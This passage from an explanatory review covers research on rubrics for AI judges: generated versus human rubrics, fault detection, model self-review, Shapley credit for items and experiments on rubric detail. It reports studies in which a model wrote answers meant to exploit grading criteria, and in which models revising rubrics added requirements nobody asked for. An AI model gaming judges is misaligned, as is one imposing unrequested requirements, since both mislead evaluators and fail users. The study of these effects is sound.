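| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% | 24.9 points |

The paper's headline figure of 27% is in percentage points. DeepSeek's relative improvement, from 57.8% to 84.9%, was 47%.

One task read, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings". The human rubric required the answer to say that the interest rate was missing and ask for it. The generated rubric checked the arithmetic under an assumed rate. As a result, the judge rejected an answer that asked for the rate and accepted one that assumed 3%.

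The gap may be smaller on ordinary answers, because Zhang and colleagues selected difficult pairs, including ones where the worse answer was longer or better formatted and ones where judge models had reasoned badly. This selection helps explain why some judges without a rubric did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Still, every condition used the same judges and answers, so the comparison is good evidence that the rubric's content mattered on these pairs.

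Zhang and colleagues also compared the generated items with the human ones. Across five drafting methods, the generated rubrics included 26% to 54% of the human items, and 54% to 76% of the generated items matched no human item. They call the unmatched items hallucinations, which seems too harsh. Most human rubrics had four to six items, so a generated rubric with 15 would almost inevitably contain some unmatched ones, and these could be sensible. The human items that the generated rubrics left out are stronger evidence of a problem.

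These results look very different from GER-Eval's, where 80% or more of a model's criteria often matched human ones. The level of detail in the criteria probably explains much of the difference, since it's easier to agree that a summary should be coherent than to agree on five exact requirements for a savings question.

Generated items were also more likely to be needlessly strict, with 13.7% rated highly rigid but of little importance to the task, compared with 8.4% of human-written items. Average rigidity was almost the same for both, so the difference came mainly from a minority of items.

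Sampling more rubrics did not improve GPT-4o-mini's accuracy, which was 48.0% with four rubrics and 46.8% with 32. Repeated refinement lowered it slightly. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy rose from 75.4% with two human-written rubric items to 85.3% with eight, compared with 58.0% when it used a full rubric it had written itself.

### Finding faults in a draft

A developer could check a rubric for faults before using it. RIFT, the taxonomy from Aich and colleagues, lists nine faults, including the vague, compound and rigid items discussed earlier. Of the other six, items that the judge can't verify threaten reliability. The remaining five threaten validity: missing requirements, items that don't fit the task, duplicate items, items that an answer can satisfy without doing what was intended, and weights that don't reflect importance.

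Models may not be good at recognising these faults. Aich and colleagues planted one fault in each of 480 copies of expert-written rubrics, then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name the fault or say that there was none. Opus was right 56.7% of the time. A simple statistical classifier identified 75.0% of the planted faults, using measures such as how many simulated experts considered each item essential. The comparison favoured the classifier, because it used the differences between each faulty rubric and its original, while Opus saw only one version.

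Opus also recognised only 18% of the 60 original rubrics as sound. Some of its complaints may have been justified, because expert rubrics have faults too. In a separate analysis, 10 of 48 expert rubrics gave more weight to items that simulated experts considered less essential. But a model that finds faults in most sound rubrics will probably make unnecessary changes when asked to improve one.

Another way to check a rubric is to measure how judges behave when they use it. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) did this for six methods that write rubrics reusable across many prompts. Inverse CAI, Auto-Rubric, AutoRule, CritiQ and PReMISE's own method derive criteria from human preferences between pairs of answers, while AgentEval works from a task description.

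One model wrote answers meant to score well on a criterion while violating its purpose, to test how easily the criterion could be exploited. An answer counted as a successful attack if the judge gave it at least 7 out of 10 and a separate model confirmed the violation. Agreement in the table is Krippendorff's alpha for three judges, and the rerun column shows how often one judge changed its choice between two answers when rerun.

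| Method | Average number of criteria | Agreement between judges | Choice changed on rerun | Human preference predicted | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-Rubric | 20.0 | 0.32 | 13.9% | 68.7% | 29.7% |
| AgentEval | 4.0 | 0.58 | 28.1% | 68.2% | 33.0% |
| AutoRule | 26.2 | 0.51 | 25.9% | 68.2% | 50.2% |
| CritiQ | 5.8 | 0.36 | 34.6% | 68.1% | 43.9% |
| Inverse CAI | 2.8 | 0.56 | 37.8% | 67.5% | 51.7% |
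| PReMISE, first draft | 20.0 | 0.53 | 26.3% | 65.0% | 46.4% |

Roy and colleagues conclude that, without repair, no method's rubric is reliable, predictive of preferences and robust to attacks all at once. AgentEval comes closest, with the highest agreement, the second-lowest rate of successful attacks, and accuracy within half a point of the best. But the judge still changed its choice in 28.1% of reruns, and a third of the attacks succeeded.

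Auto-Rubric's results show why noise and disagreement need separate tests. When the same judge was rerun with its rubrics, it rarely changed its choice, but different judges agreed less than with any other method. A developer who only reran the same judge would have concluded that Auto-Rubric's rubrics were the steadiest of the six. The number of criteria had no clear relation to agreement in this comparison.

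Roy and colleagues then repaired the PReMISE rubrics in two ways. When they kept only criteria on which the preferred answer usually scored higher, the share of preferences predicted rose from 65.0% to 68.6%. To make the rubrics harder to exploit, they had a model add conditions, exceptions and caps on scores. They accepted an edit only if fewer attacks succeeded on separate test data and agreement between judges stayed above a set level. These edits reduced the attack success rate from 46.4% to 36.0% and barely changed agreement (0.53 to 0.52).

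Without the limit on lost agreement, successful attacks fell to 29.9%, but agreement also fell to 0.49, and the share of choices that changed on rerun rose from 26.3% to 31.3%. This is modest evidence that extra conditions can make grading less consistent. The edits also changed what the criteria meant, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of detail.

### What models change when they review a rubric

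In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, asking a model to check a rubric for gaps and ambiguities usually made good rubrics worse. Asgari and colleagues started with hand-written rubrics that passed 97.2% of correct Recon reports and had Claude models revise them over four rounds. After Opus's revisions, the rubrics passed 5.6% of correct reports, and 11.1% in a second attempt. They passed 5.6% after Haiku's revisions and 63.9% after Sonnet's.

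Most of the additions required advice on fixing the problems, which was not part of the task. The Opus rubrics ended with 13 such requirements across the 12 environments, up from one. In the payroll environment, each change might look reasonable by itself, but together they made the rubric useless. Three of the nine final items each failed every correct report. They required advice on closing the folder, a mention of missing logs on another account, and a mention of one of several minor weaknesses.

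When Asgari and colleagues kept the number of items fixed, the share of correct reports passed still fell to 72.2%, so the number of items doesn't explain the drop. The resulting rubric was safe on Recon only when the model was limited to deleting or merging items.

Rubrics revised using human-style labels deteriorated differently. Asgari and colleagues showed Opus 36 reports labelled pass or fail, along with the judge's verdicts under Opus's own draft rubric. Opus used these to revise the rubric, making advice optional and adding an item that required reports to mention any other real weakness in the inventory. With the new rubric, the judge passed over 80% of correct reports, up from 5.6%, and caught all 12 reports that omitted a weakness nobody had planned for.

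When Opus later reviewed this rubric without the labels, it deleted the new item in nearly every environment, calling it vague in one of its notes. The share of unexpected omissions caught fell to 25.0% in one attempt and 8.3% in another. Sonnet replaced the open-ended item with a fixed list of weaknesses, and its share also fell to 25.0%. Haiku sometimes wrote the expected answer into the item, and its share fell to 66.7%. There were only 12 such reports, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the fall is too large to be due to chance.

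The item was vague in the sense that it did not name the weaknesses to look for, but this also let it catch ones its author hadn't anticipated. Making it more precise defeated that purpose.

Having the model test its own rubric did not help either. In another experiment, Opus wrote example reports with the verdicts they should get, and a judge graded them using the rubric. The judge's verdicts matched Opus's on 71 or 72 of the 72 examples in every round, but the rubric passed only 5.6% of the real correct reports. Opus had included advice in its examples of good reports, so they met the unnecessary requirements in its rubric.

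The pattern also appeared with labels from real annotators. On RAGTruth, a rubric that Opus had revised using labels passed 71.4% of faithful answers, but only 46.4% after one round of review without labels. On SummEdits, the figure fell from 78.4% to 54.9%. It fell to 70.6% even when revisions were limited to deleting and merging items, because merging produced longer items.

In all these cases, the rubric moved towards the model's own idea of good work.

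### Dividing an outcome between the items

To find out which items cause these errors, Asgari and colleagues use the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. Here the players are the items, and the result is a fail under the all-must-pass rule. The answer and the judge's item verdicts stay fixed. The method goes through every order in which the items could be added to an empty rubric, and credits an item each time adding it changes the overall result from pass to fail.

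Suppose a rubric for the wet-glass question has three items:

- A: the water comes from the air.
- B: vapour turns into liquid.
- C: the answer mentions the dew point.

A pupil writes, "Water from the air sticks to the cold glass." The judge says yes to A and no to B and C. There are six possible orders:

| Order | Item that changes the verdict to fail |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | B |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | B |
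| B, C, A | B |
| C, A, B | C |
| C, B, A | C |

B changes the verdict in three of the six orders and so does C, so each gets 3/6, or one half. A never changes it and gets 0. The same reasoning works for any number of items. If *F* is the set of items that an answer fails, whichever of them comes first changes the verdict, and each is equally likely to come first in a random order. Therefore

Shapley value of an item = 1/|F| if the answer fails the item, and 0 otherwise

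where |F| is the number of failed items. Shapley values usually require a calculation over every possible group of players, but this formula needs only one pass through the stored verdicts. It applies only to the all-must-pass rule, and it assumes that the judge's verdict on one item doesn't depend on which others are present. In Asgari and colleagues' tests, putting an item in a longer or shorter checklist changed 2.1% to 3.5% of verdicts, about as many as simply rerunning the judge.

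The shares become useful when there are labels showing which answers deserve to pass. An item's shares for flawed answers add up to its catch credit, and its shares for correct answers add up to its false-fail blame. It has a unique catch when it is the only item that fails a flawed answer. Here are four answers to the wet-glass question:

| Answer | Label | Items failed | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
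| Water seeps through the glass | flawed | A, B, C | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Water from the air sticks to the cold glass | flawed | B, C | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Vapour in the drink cools below its dew point, turns into liquid and soaks through | flawed | A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The cold glass makes water vapour in the air turn into liquid | correct | C | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A has a catch credit of 1.33, and B and C have 0.83 each, for a total of three, the number of flawed answers caught. C also has all the blame for the correct answer that failed. A should stay because deleting it would let the third answer pass. Deleting C would let the correct answer pass without losing any catches, because B still fails the second answer. Deleting only B would also be safe, but deleting both B and C would let the second answer pass, so the shares need recalculating after each change.

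Self-review went wrong because the models deleted useful items. Of the 186 items they deleted from Recon rubrics, 78 had each been the only item to catch at least one flawed report, while only two had any share of the blame for failing a correct report. The second number is low partly because the starting rubrics failed few correct reports.

### Deciding which revisions to accept

Asgari and colleagues use these quantities in a change-control gate, which accepts or rejects each proposed edit. The gate rejects any edit that deletes an item with a unique catch or adds an item with false-fail blame. It also rejects a rewrite that would lose a unique catch or fail another correct answer. In the wet-glass example, the gate would keep A and would have rejected C.

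The gate needs test answers, some correct and some flawed, each labelled pass or fail. It doesn't need written explanations or labels for individual rubric items, because the judge's stored verdicts show which items each answer failed. But where every task has its own rubric, as on Recon, every task needs its own labelled answers, which could be expensive for a benchmark with thousands of tasks.

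Revising a rubric to catch rare flaws takes more than one labelled example of each flaw. Asgari and colleagues left out each report's own label when choosing the rubric to grade it. Each environment had only one report with an unexpected omission, so without that label there was no evidence that the open-ended coverage item was useful. The gate allowed the models to delete the item, and the share of unexpected omissions caught fell to between 25% and 50%.

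To prevent this, the strongest version also freezes every item that came from a human author or from labelled examples. This requires a record of where each item came from but no extra labels. With both protections, the hand-written rubrics still passed 91.7% to 95.8% of correct reports after revision, and the rubrics learned from labelled examples caught every unexpected omission. The one clear failure was a Sonnet revision that reduced the share of correct reports passed from 75.0% to 58.3%. The software had wrongly treated a rewritten item as new. That item failed only one correct report per environment, so ignoring that report's label hid the damage.

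On RAGTruth, the combined gate kept the pass rate for faithful answers at 71.4%, compared with 48.2% after two rounds of unrestricted review. On SummEdits, it recovered only about half the loss, partly because some of what had been learned from the labels was in clauses within items that the gate had not frozen.

A simpler option is to accept or reject each revision as a whole, based on its results on labelled answers. This worked as well as the combined gate on RAGTruth. On Recon, however, it accepted a Sonnet revision that changed no verdicts in the four labelled environments but lowered the share of correct reports that passed in the other eight from 95.8% to 70.8%.

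Gates also preserve gaps in the original rubric. The hand-written rubric still caught none of the unexpected omissions after Opus revised it under the combined gate.

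## Experiments that compare detailed rubrics with simpler instructions

On Recon, models made good rubrics worse by adding requirements. Other researchers have tested more generally whether extra detail helps a judge, by having judges grade the same answers with more and less guidance. Most measured how closely the judges' grades matched human grades, so a poor result for a detailed rubric doesn't by itself mean that the grades varied more.

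### The experts' own rubric against elaborated versions

The broadest comparison comes from RAND, where Dev and colleagues tested five grading methods with five judges: GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, the "mini" version of each, and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The judges graded four kinds of work that people had already scored:

- PERSUADE: 235 argumentative essays by school pupils, on a scale from 1 to 6.
- HarmBench: 596 chatbot replies to harmful requests, on a scale from 0 to 3.
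- BioTAQ: 48 answers to specialised biology questions, each with its own list of 1 to 22 required elements.
- TwistDNA: 70 logs of AI agents attempting laboratory-ordering tasks, on a scale from 0 to 6.

Besides using a single rubric, they split the grading into parts, with a list of items for BioTAQ and TwistDNA and criteria decomposition for PERSUADE and HarmBench. They also tried metaprompting, in which a model rewrites the rubric, and DSPy, a software framework that tests versions of a prompt to find the one with the smallest error on model-written practice answers.

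These are GPT-4.1's normalised errors, where lower is better:

| | Single rubric | Divided into parts | Rewritten by a model | DSPy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE | 0.134 | 0.136 | 0.131 | 0.202 |
| HarmBench | 0.098 | 0.235 | 0.436 | 0.469 |
| BioTAQ | 0.120 | 0.144 | 0.129 | 0.122 |
| TwistDNA | 0.038 | 0.086 | 0.133 | 0.188 |

On HarmBench, GPT-4.1 was about 0.3 points away from the human score with the original rubric, 0.7 with the decomposed one and 1.3 with the rewritten one, on a scale three points wide. On the essays, rewriting the rubric made almost no difference. The rewritten rubric gave a larger error than the original in 16 of the 20 combinations of judge and benchmark, a smaller error in three and the same error in one, though many of the differences are well within the margin of error.

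The single rubric is only comparatively simple, since it describes every level of the scale and, on BioTAQ, includes the experts' full list of required elements. The results are therefore good evidence for using an expert's rubric unchanged, but they don't show how well a few broad principles would have worked. Dev and colleagues also report that, with the single rubric, their judges' error was 9 to 25 percentage points lower than that of weaker models using the same rubric. That difference measures the advantage of a better judge rather than a shorter text.

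Each method ran only once, with random sampling turned off (temperature 0), so the errors can't show how much results vary between runs. But they do give some evidence against the suggestion that elaborate rubrics add noise. Four of the five judges had errors between 0.098 and 0.146 with the original HarmBench rubric, but 0.436 or 0.437 with the rewritten one. Random noise is unlikely to produce such similar errors in four models.

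The same four-way match also appears on TwistDNA with the DSPy prompts. Four judges had an error of 0.188, and their average differences from the baseline judge were identical to four decimal places, as were the standard errors. They almost certainly gave the same scores to nearly all the logs, perhaps one score for every log. GPT-4.1's error was five times as large as with the single rubric, but disagreement between these four judges practically disappeared, so neither noise nor disagreement explains the larger error.

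All five judges date from 2024 or early 2025 and are well behind current models, which may cope better with long prompts.

### Longer and shorter versions of the same guidance

*Do We Need a Detailed Rubric for Automated Essay Scoring* (Yoshida, 2025) tested the effect of changing only the length of the grading text. Four judges graded 12,100 essays by learners of English from the TOEFL language test, using the test's own 375-word rubric, a 78-word summary of it, or only an instruction to rate the essay from 0 to 5. Both rubrics described every level. Yoshida converted the scores to low, medium and high to match the available expert ratings, then measured agreement between the two using quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily than small ones.

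Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3 70B agreed with the experts significantly more when given the full rubric than the short one, but the difference was less than 0.01. GPT-4o mini showed no significant difference between the two. All three agreed with the experts more with either rubric than with none. Gemini 1.5 Flash agreed with them less as the rubric grew. It gave higher scores when it had more detail, so its problem was increasing leniency, which is a bias rather than random variation.

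Converting the scores to three levels may hide some effects of the longer rubric. If it helped a judge tell a 4 from a 5, the results would not show it, because both count as high. Still, the short rubric did almost as well with much less text. GPT-4o mini's prompts averaged 619 tokens with the short rubric and 993 with the full one. None of the judges was very good. Their kappa was around 0.6, while 0.8 to 0.9 is typical between experts.

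*Evaluating the Evaluator*, a 2025 conference paper by Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, compared several levels of guidance for a model judge. It covered 34 quality criteria from eight datasets, including news summaries, stories, conversations and step-by-step reasoning. The generic prompt asked the judge to rate the quality of a text from 1 to 5. The next prompt also named a criterion, such as "logicality", without defining it. The full rubric added a definition and a description of each score, so that a story "full of absurd things" got 1 for logicality.

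The measure was the Pearson correlation with human scores, which is 1 when the two sets of scores, plotted against each other, fall exactly on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation.

| Judge | Generic | Criterion named | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.269 | 0.310 | 0.313 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
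| Phi-3 Medium | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |
| Mistral | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 |

The average of the six correlations rises from 0.304 to 0.341 when the prompt names the criterion, and to 0.358 with the full rubric. About two-thirds of the gain comes from naming the criterion, which takes one or two words. Only the two small models at the bottom of the table gained much from the rest of the rubric, and Phi-3 did worse with it.

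Dev and colleagues first cite this paper as evidence that more detailed rubrics modestly improve grading, and later as a finding that detail and accuracy are unrelated. The first description fits the average better, though the second is close to true of GPT-4 Turbo when the prompt names the criterion.

The average also hides large differences between criteria. For harmlessness, the correlation rose from 0.486 with the generic prompt to 0.749 when the prompt named the criterion and 0.928 with the full rubric. For fluency, it stayed at about 0.31 throughout, and for insightfulness, the full rubric lowered it from 0.444 to 0.339. The full rubric helped most with criteria about how engaging a text is. Murugadoss and colleagues suggest that models already have a good idea of what people mean by ordinary text quality but need less common criteria explained.

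A Pearson correlation is not affected by a constant difference in strictness. If a detailed rubric made a judge take one point off every text, the correlation would stay the same, but Dev and colleagues' error measure would get worse. This is one reason to be careful when comparing the two studies.

### What examples and context add

Adding examples of graded work can also make a rubric longer. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) tested this with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*. The judges scored school essays on three questions, using four or five traits for each, such as organisation and word choice. One version of the prompt had only the trait's rubric. The edited version added context and three example essays (strong, middling and weak) with their human scores. In both versions, the judge scored each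 trait in a separate call. They measured agreement using Kendall's tau between the judge's ranking and the human one.

With GPT-4o, the extra material in the edited prompt gave significantly higher agreement for all 13 combinations of question and trait, and the average tau rose from 0.55 to 0.60, matching Llama's average without that material. With Llama, the edited prompt gave significantly higher agreement for two combinations and significantly lower agreement for three, and the average stayed at 0.60.

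More examples sometimes helped too. The official rubrics for giving each essay one overall score came with 10 to 18 example essays. Cutting these to three lowered GPT-4o's agreement from 0.437 to 0.387 on the first question and lowered it slightly on the second, but raised it from 0.629 to 0.644 on the third. Huynh and colleagues note that only the examples for the first two questions explained their scores. Those explanations may have been what made the extra examples useful.

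They also conclude that complex rubrics tend to lower agreement. They compared how well GPT-4o agreed with people on overall scores and on trait scores, using the trait scores it gave in a single call. On the first question, which had the most complicated overall rubric, it agreed better on four of the five traits than on the overall score. On each of the other two, it agreed better on the overall score than on three of the four traits. But the questions also differed in their essays and traits, and different people had given the overall scores and the trait scores, so complexity may not explain the pattern. To test complexity, the judges would have to grade the same essays with both a simple rubric and a complicated one.

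One of their results concerns between-rubric variance, which few of the other experiments measure. They compared GPT-4o's overall ranking of the essays with the ranking implied by its own trait scores. On the first question, adding context and examples to the trait rubrics raised the agreement between the two rankings from 0.756 to 0.839. Agreement was 0.591 for human graders, with different people giving the overall and trait scores. In this case, the added material made the judge's grades depend less on the form of the rubric. The same change made no difference to GPT-4o on a second task, which was to check whether models had followed instructions.

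### Item by item or as a whole

The experts had already listed the required elements for BioTAQ, so Dev and colleagues could test a separate call for each one while leaving the text nearly unchanged. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell from 0.263 to 0.155 when it judged one element at a time. The two mini models also improved, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did slightly worse. Dev and colleagues suggest that smaller models have trouble tracking many criteria at once. With only 48 answers, all these differences are uncertain, although Claude's two confidence intervals barely overlap. On TwistDNA, separate calls made all five judges less accurate.

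Huynh and colleagues found no consistent winner either. On instruction-following, GPT-4o's overall scores agreed with people's at a tau of 0.536, and its separate yes/no verdicts agreed with people's at 0.464. Asking all the yes/no questions in one call lowered the second figure to 0.167, because the judge was heavily biased towards "yes". The first two figures are only loosely comparable, since they use different human grades on different scales. The drop to 0.167 is firmer evidence, and it matches other researchers' findings on batching items.

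Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, tried using a checklist only where the judge seemed unsure. Each judge first graded an answer ten times without a checklist. If its verdicts varied by more than a set amount, it graded the answer again with a checklist written by GPT-4o. When choosing between two answers, for example, a judge that voted seven to three would get the checklist if the threshold was three dissenting votes or fewer.

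They compared selective use of checklists with using them for every answer and for none, with eight judges and six ways of writing the checklists. Selective use made a statistically significant difference in 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and checklist type on 885 pairs of answers, but in none on 250 answers that the judges scored from 1 to 5. The second test was less likely to detect a difference because the human scores were inconsistent, with a correlation between annotators of only 0.353 on the easier tasks and 0.519 on the harder ones.

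On the pairs, six of the eight judges did worst without a checklist, though GPT-4o did not. On the scored answers, half the judges did worst with the basic checklist, and no way of writing checklists was best for every judge. Furuhashi and colleagues also tested their smallest judge with checklist items removed one at a time. In the checklists that had moved its grades further from the human ones, removing an item improved agreement with them for about 40% of items, but the effect of any one item was generally small.

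In this study, the judge answered yes, no or "not applicable" to each item and then gave its own overall verdict. It could therefore treat a failed item as unimportant, as an examiner can when giving a global rating after a checklist. We can't tell from these results how the same checklists would have done with a fixed aggregation rule, which can be much stricter, as the RAGTruth comparison showed.

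### Finding one planted fault

*Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest results in favour of finer grading. Its benchmark, REFLECT, tests whether judges notice faults in the work of research agents, which search for information and write long reports. Each of the benchmark's 472 pairs contains an agent's original work and a copy in which a model has introduced one fault, such as a claim that the evidence doesn't support. Some faults are in the final report, and others are in the record of how the agent reasoned or used its tools. Two annotators checked every pair. A judge succeeds only if it scores the original strictly higher than the copy.

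With four judges, the researchers varied the guidance and the amount of the agent's work that the judge considered at once. The judge gave either one overall score or a score on each dimension of a rubric, which the researchers averaged. It assessed either the whole report or record, or individual passages or steps. The table gives the percentage of pairs that three of the judges got right:

| Judge and material | Whole work, overall score | Whole work, rubric | Parts, overall score | Parts, rubric |
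|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reports | 32.0 | 38.0 | 34.8 | 55.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, reports | 12.5 | 32.5 | 23.2 | 56.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, reports | 14.5 | 39.5 | 37.6 | 45.5 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning records | 22.9 | 37.1 | 56.4 | 55.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, reasoning records | 25.0 | 24.1 | 55.7 | 55.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning records | 0.0 | 0.0 | 34.3 | 21.4 |

Judging parts did better than judging the whole in every comparison, by more than 30 points in several. On reports, the rubric helped every judge, with the largest gain, 33.7 points, for Gemini judging passages. On reasoning records, the rubric helped GPT-5.4 when it judged the whole record but made Qwen3-32B less accurate when it judged single steps. Wang and colleagues suggest that scoring several dimensions while following a long record can be too much for a weaker judge, so the added structure acts as noise. They don't report repeated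 gradings, which would show whether this noise is run-to-run variance.

The paper's "fine-grained judging" divides the agent's work, not the rubric. It shows the judge the altered passage directly, whereas in a long report the judge might never examine that passage closely. But judges who considered the whole work were better at noticing shallow reflection and drift from the topic, which may not be visible in any one step. Using the method in ordinary grading would also require a way to combine the scores for dozens of passages.

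The scoring rule exaggerates some of the differences, because a tie counts as a failure. If a judge gives both versions of a report 8 out of 10, it has missed a small fault but hasn't preferred the faulty version. With a rubric of five dimensions, the same judge might lower the faulty version's score on one dimension from 8 to 7, and the averages of 8.0 and 7.8 would count as a success. Part of the rubric's advantage could come from this finer scale. Ties are also the most likely explanation for Qwen3-32B's score of 0.0% on whole reasoning records, since a judge that guessed without ties would be right about half the time.

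### Items written for the question

A judge may also do better with items that are specific to the question. Dhole and Agichtein (2026), in *RubricRAG*, tested this on HealthBench with several judges from the Qwen family. For each medical question, the judge scored a good answer and a bad one in one of four ways:

- It gave a single score without a rubric.
- It used five general items: accuracy, completeness, communication quality, awareness of context and following instructions.
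- It used more specific items from a set of 37 that many questions share.
- It used items that physicians had written for that question alone.

With each rubric, the judge assessed one item per call, and the score was the sum of the points for the items met. Judges preferred the good answer most often when they used the question-specific items. The set of 37 items also did better than no rubric. The five general items often produced ties because judges marked them as met by both answers.

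The way the researchers made the bad answers probably favored the specific items. Physicians wrote the good answers, while a model wrote the bad ones by answering each question while following rubrics from other, randomly chosen questions. A reply about a child's fever might cover what a physician wanted to see in a reply about insomnia. Such a reply could seem clear and careful, and so meet several general items, but it would fail most items about fever. An on-topic bad answer with one subtle medical error would be a harder test.

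Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with a general preference for short rubrics. Judges graded the same answers in the same way, one item at a time, and did better when the items contained more detail about the question.

Most of these experiments don't measure agreement between judges, but Lin did, using the Taiwanese examination questions. With detailed criteria, differences between judges accounted for only 0.2% of the score variance, which is strong evidence that detailed guidance doesn't have to make judges disagree. But the judges agreed just as closely without the criteria, and their scores diverged only when Lin also removed the official answer. Knowing the correct answer seems to have kept the judges in agreement, and a brief prompt can supply that answer as well as a long rubric can.

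### What could reconcile the results

No experiment has varied all the likely causes together, so any explanation of why these studies disagree is partly a guess. The strength of the judge clearly matters, but its effect isn't consistent. Detail added almost nothing for GPT-4 Turbo but helped Llama 3 8B and Mistral a fair amount, and separate items helped the smaller judges on BioTAQ. This fits the idea that a rubric supplies knowledge a weak judge lacks. Yet rubrics made Phi-3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash less accurate, as well as Qwen3-32B on reasoning records. A rubric also gives the judge more to read and apply, which may hurt a weak judge more than the rubric's information helps it. Long prompts can't be the whole reason, since Gemini's averaged only about 1,000 tokens.

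The length of the answer matters most in deciding how the judge should read it. On REFLECT, the judges did better when they looked at one part of a long piece of work. The TwistDNA logs can also run to tens of thousands of tokens, but there the method divided the rubric into separate calls, and the judge still had to search the log for each element. The separate calls made its grades worse. These results are compatible if the main difficulty with long answers is finding the evidence. Shorter answers have less text to search, and on the TOEFL essays a 78-word rubric was nearly enough.

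Detailed guidance seems to help when it contains information the judge model could not have inferred. This would explain why official answers helped in Lin's study and why the full rubric in Murugadoss and colleagues' experiment helped most with engagement, one of the more subjective qualities. It accounts for both results better than the idea that detailed rubrics do best on objective tasks, which fits only Lin's. A model can't infer which answer an examination board accepts or what a particular group of annotators meant by an engaging story, though it can already interpret "fluent" fairly well. Scored example essays also contain information the model couldn't infer, which may be why they helped GPT-4o.

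This may also be why it matters who wrote the rubric. In the RAND experiments, a model wrote the elaborated versions from the original rubric and, for metaprompting, a sample of the questions. It could add rules and edge cases, but it had no further information about how the experts had graded. The original rubric also had an advantage because the people who produced the reference scores had used it. Any rewriting that changed its meaning would increase the error, even if the new rubric was just as sensible. In the experiments by Dhole and Agichtein, physicians wrote the most detailed items. Zhang and colleagues' comparison on RubricBench also suggests that who writes the rubric matters, since judges made far more correct choices with human-written rubrics than with their own.

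Finally, the studies use different measures, so the same detailed rubric could do well in one study and badly in another. REFLECT and the HealthBench test measure whether a judge can tell a better answer from a worse one, which favors a rubric that spreads scores out. Dev and colleagues measure how far a score is from the experts' score, so a rubric that lowers all the scores does badly even if it ranks the answers perfectly.

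The experiments also differed in what they varied, so the table separates comparisons that changed the amount of guidance from those that changed whether the judge worked item by item or gave one overall judgement.

| Comparison | Did the amount of text vary? | Did item-by-item or holistic use vary? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dev and colleagues: rewritten or original rubric | Yes | No | Little difference on essays, much larger errors on HarmBench |
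| Dev and colleagues: list of items or single rubric | Hardly | Yes | Smaller judges improved on BioTAQ; all judges did worse on TwistDNA |
| Dev and colleagues: decomposed or single rubric | Yes | Yes | Larger errors for all five judges on both benchmarks |
| Yoshida: full, short or no rubric | Yes | No | Full and short nearly equal for three judges; detail hurt the fourth |
| Murugadoss and colleagues: generic prompt, named criterion or full rubric | Yes | No | Small average gain, larger for some criteria and small models |
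| Huynh and colleagues: with or without examples and context | Yes | No | Better for GPT-4o on essays, mixed for Llama |
| Huynh and colleagues: separate or overall scores | Yes | Yes | No consistent winner |
| Furuhashi and colleagues: checklist for all, some or no answers | Yes | Partly, since an overall verdict followed the items | Some gains on pairs, none from selective use on scored answers |
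| Wang and colleagues: rubric or overall score | Yes | Yes | Better on reports, mixed on reasoning records |
| Wang and colleagues: parts or whole of the work | No | No, since the work was divided and not the rubric | Parts better in every comparison |
| Dhole and Agichtein: general, shared or question-specific items | Yes | No | Question-specific items best |
| Lin: with or without criteria, official answer kept | Yes | No | Agreement between judges almost unchanged |

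## Grading from broad principles, and when it is preferred

A judge that grades from broad principles receives a few statements of what good work is like and has to decide what they require of each answer. Even the short rubric in Yoshida's essay study gave more guidance, because it described every level of the scale.

### One answer graded from principles

A teacher could grade the wet-glass question with the three principles from the earlier example, on truth, explanation and relevance. The judge's prompt would contain the question, the pupil's answer, the principles and instructions such as these:

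1. Decide what each principle requires for this question.
2. Quote the parts of the answer that bear on it.
3. Explain how well the answer meets each principle and how serious any shortcomings are.
4. Give one overall score from 0 to 10 or, when comparing two answers, name the better one.

With a checklist, the teacher does step 1 before seeing any answers, and the aggregation rule does the weighing.

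Suppose a pupil writes, "I put blue food colouring in the water and the drops outside were still clear, so they don't come through the glass. They come from the air. On a humid day there's so much water vapour in the air that when the cold glass cools it slightly, some turns into drops."

This answer meets four of the six items on the earlier checklist, missing the two that require naming condensation and mentioning the dew point. It fails under an all-must-pass rule and scores 0.67 under a weighted sum, the same as the two-sentence answer that didn't explain why humidity matters. The checklist has no item for the food-colouring test because the teacher didn't expect one. A judge working from the principles could quote the sentence about humid air as the explanation, note that the test rules out a common misconception, and give the answer 9 out of 10. The judge would deduct little for the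 missing terms, since the question asked for a reason.

Principles can also make a judge too generous. Suppose a teacher asks for a worksheet on heating crystals over a Bunsen burner, and school policy requires every such worksheet to tell pupils to wear eye protection. One worksheet is accurate, clear and on topic, but omits this instruction. None of the three principles covers safety, so a judge could reasonably give it 9 out of 10. A judge using a checklist with an item on eye protection would catch the omission.

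A fourth principle, that pupils should be able to follow the worksheet safely, would help only if the judge thought of goggles. One judge might, while another might accept a warning about hot glass. The judges on Recon made the same kind of mistake when they gave free-form verdicts and passed most of the reports that were missing a finding.

### Rules and standards

Lawmakers face a similar choice. They can set a speed limit of 30 miles per hour, which is a rule, or require people to drive at a reasonable speed, which is a standard. As Kaplow (1992) defines the terms in *Rules Versus Standards*, lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, while a court decides what a standard requires afterwards, when it judges a case.

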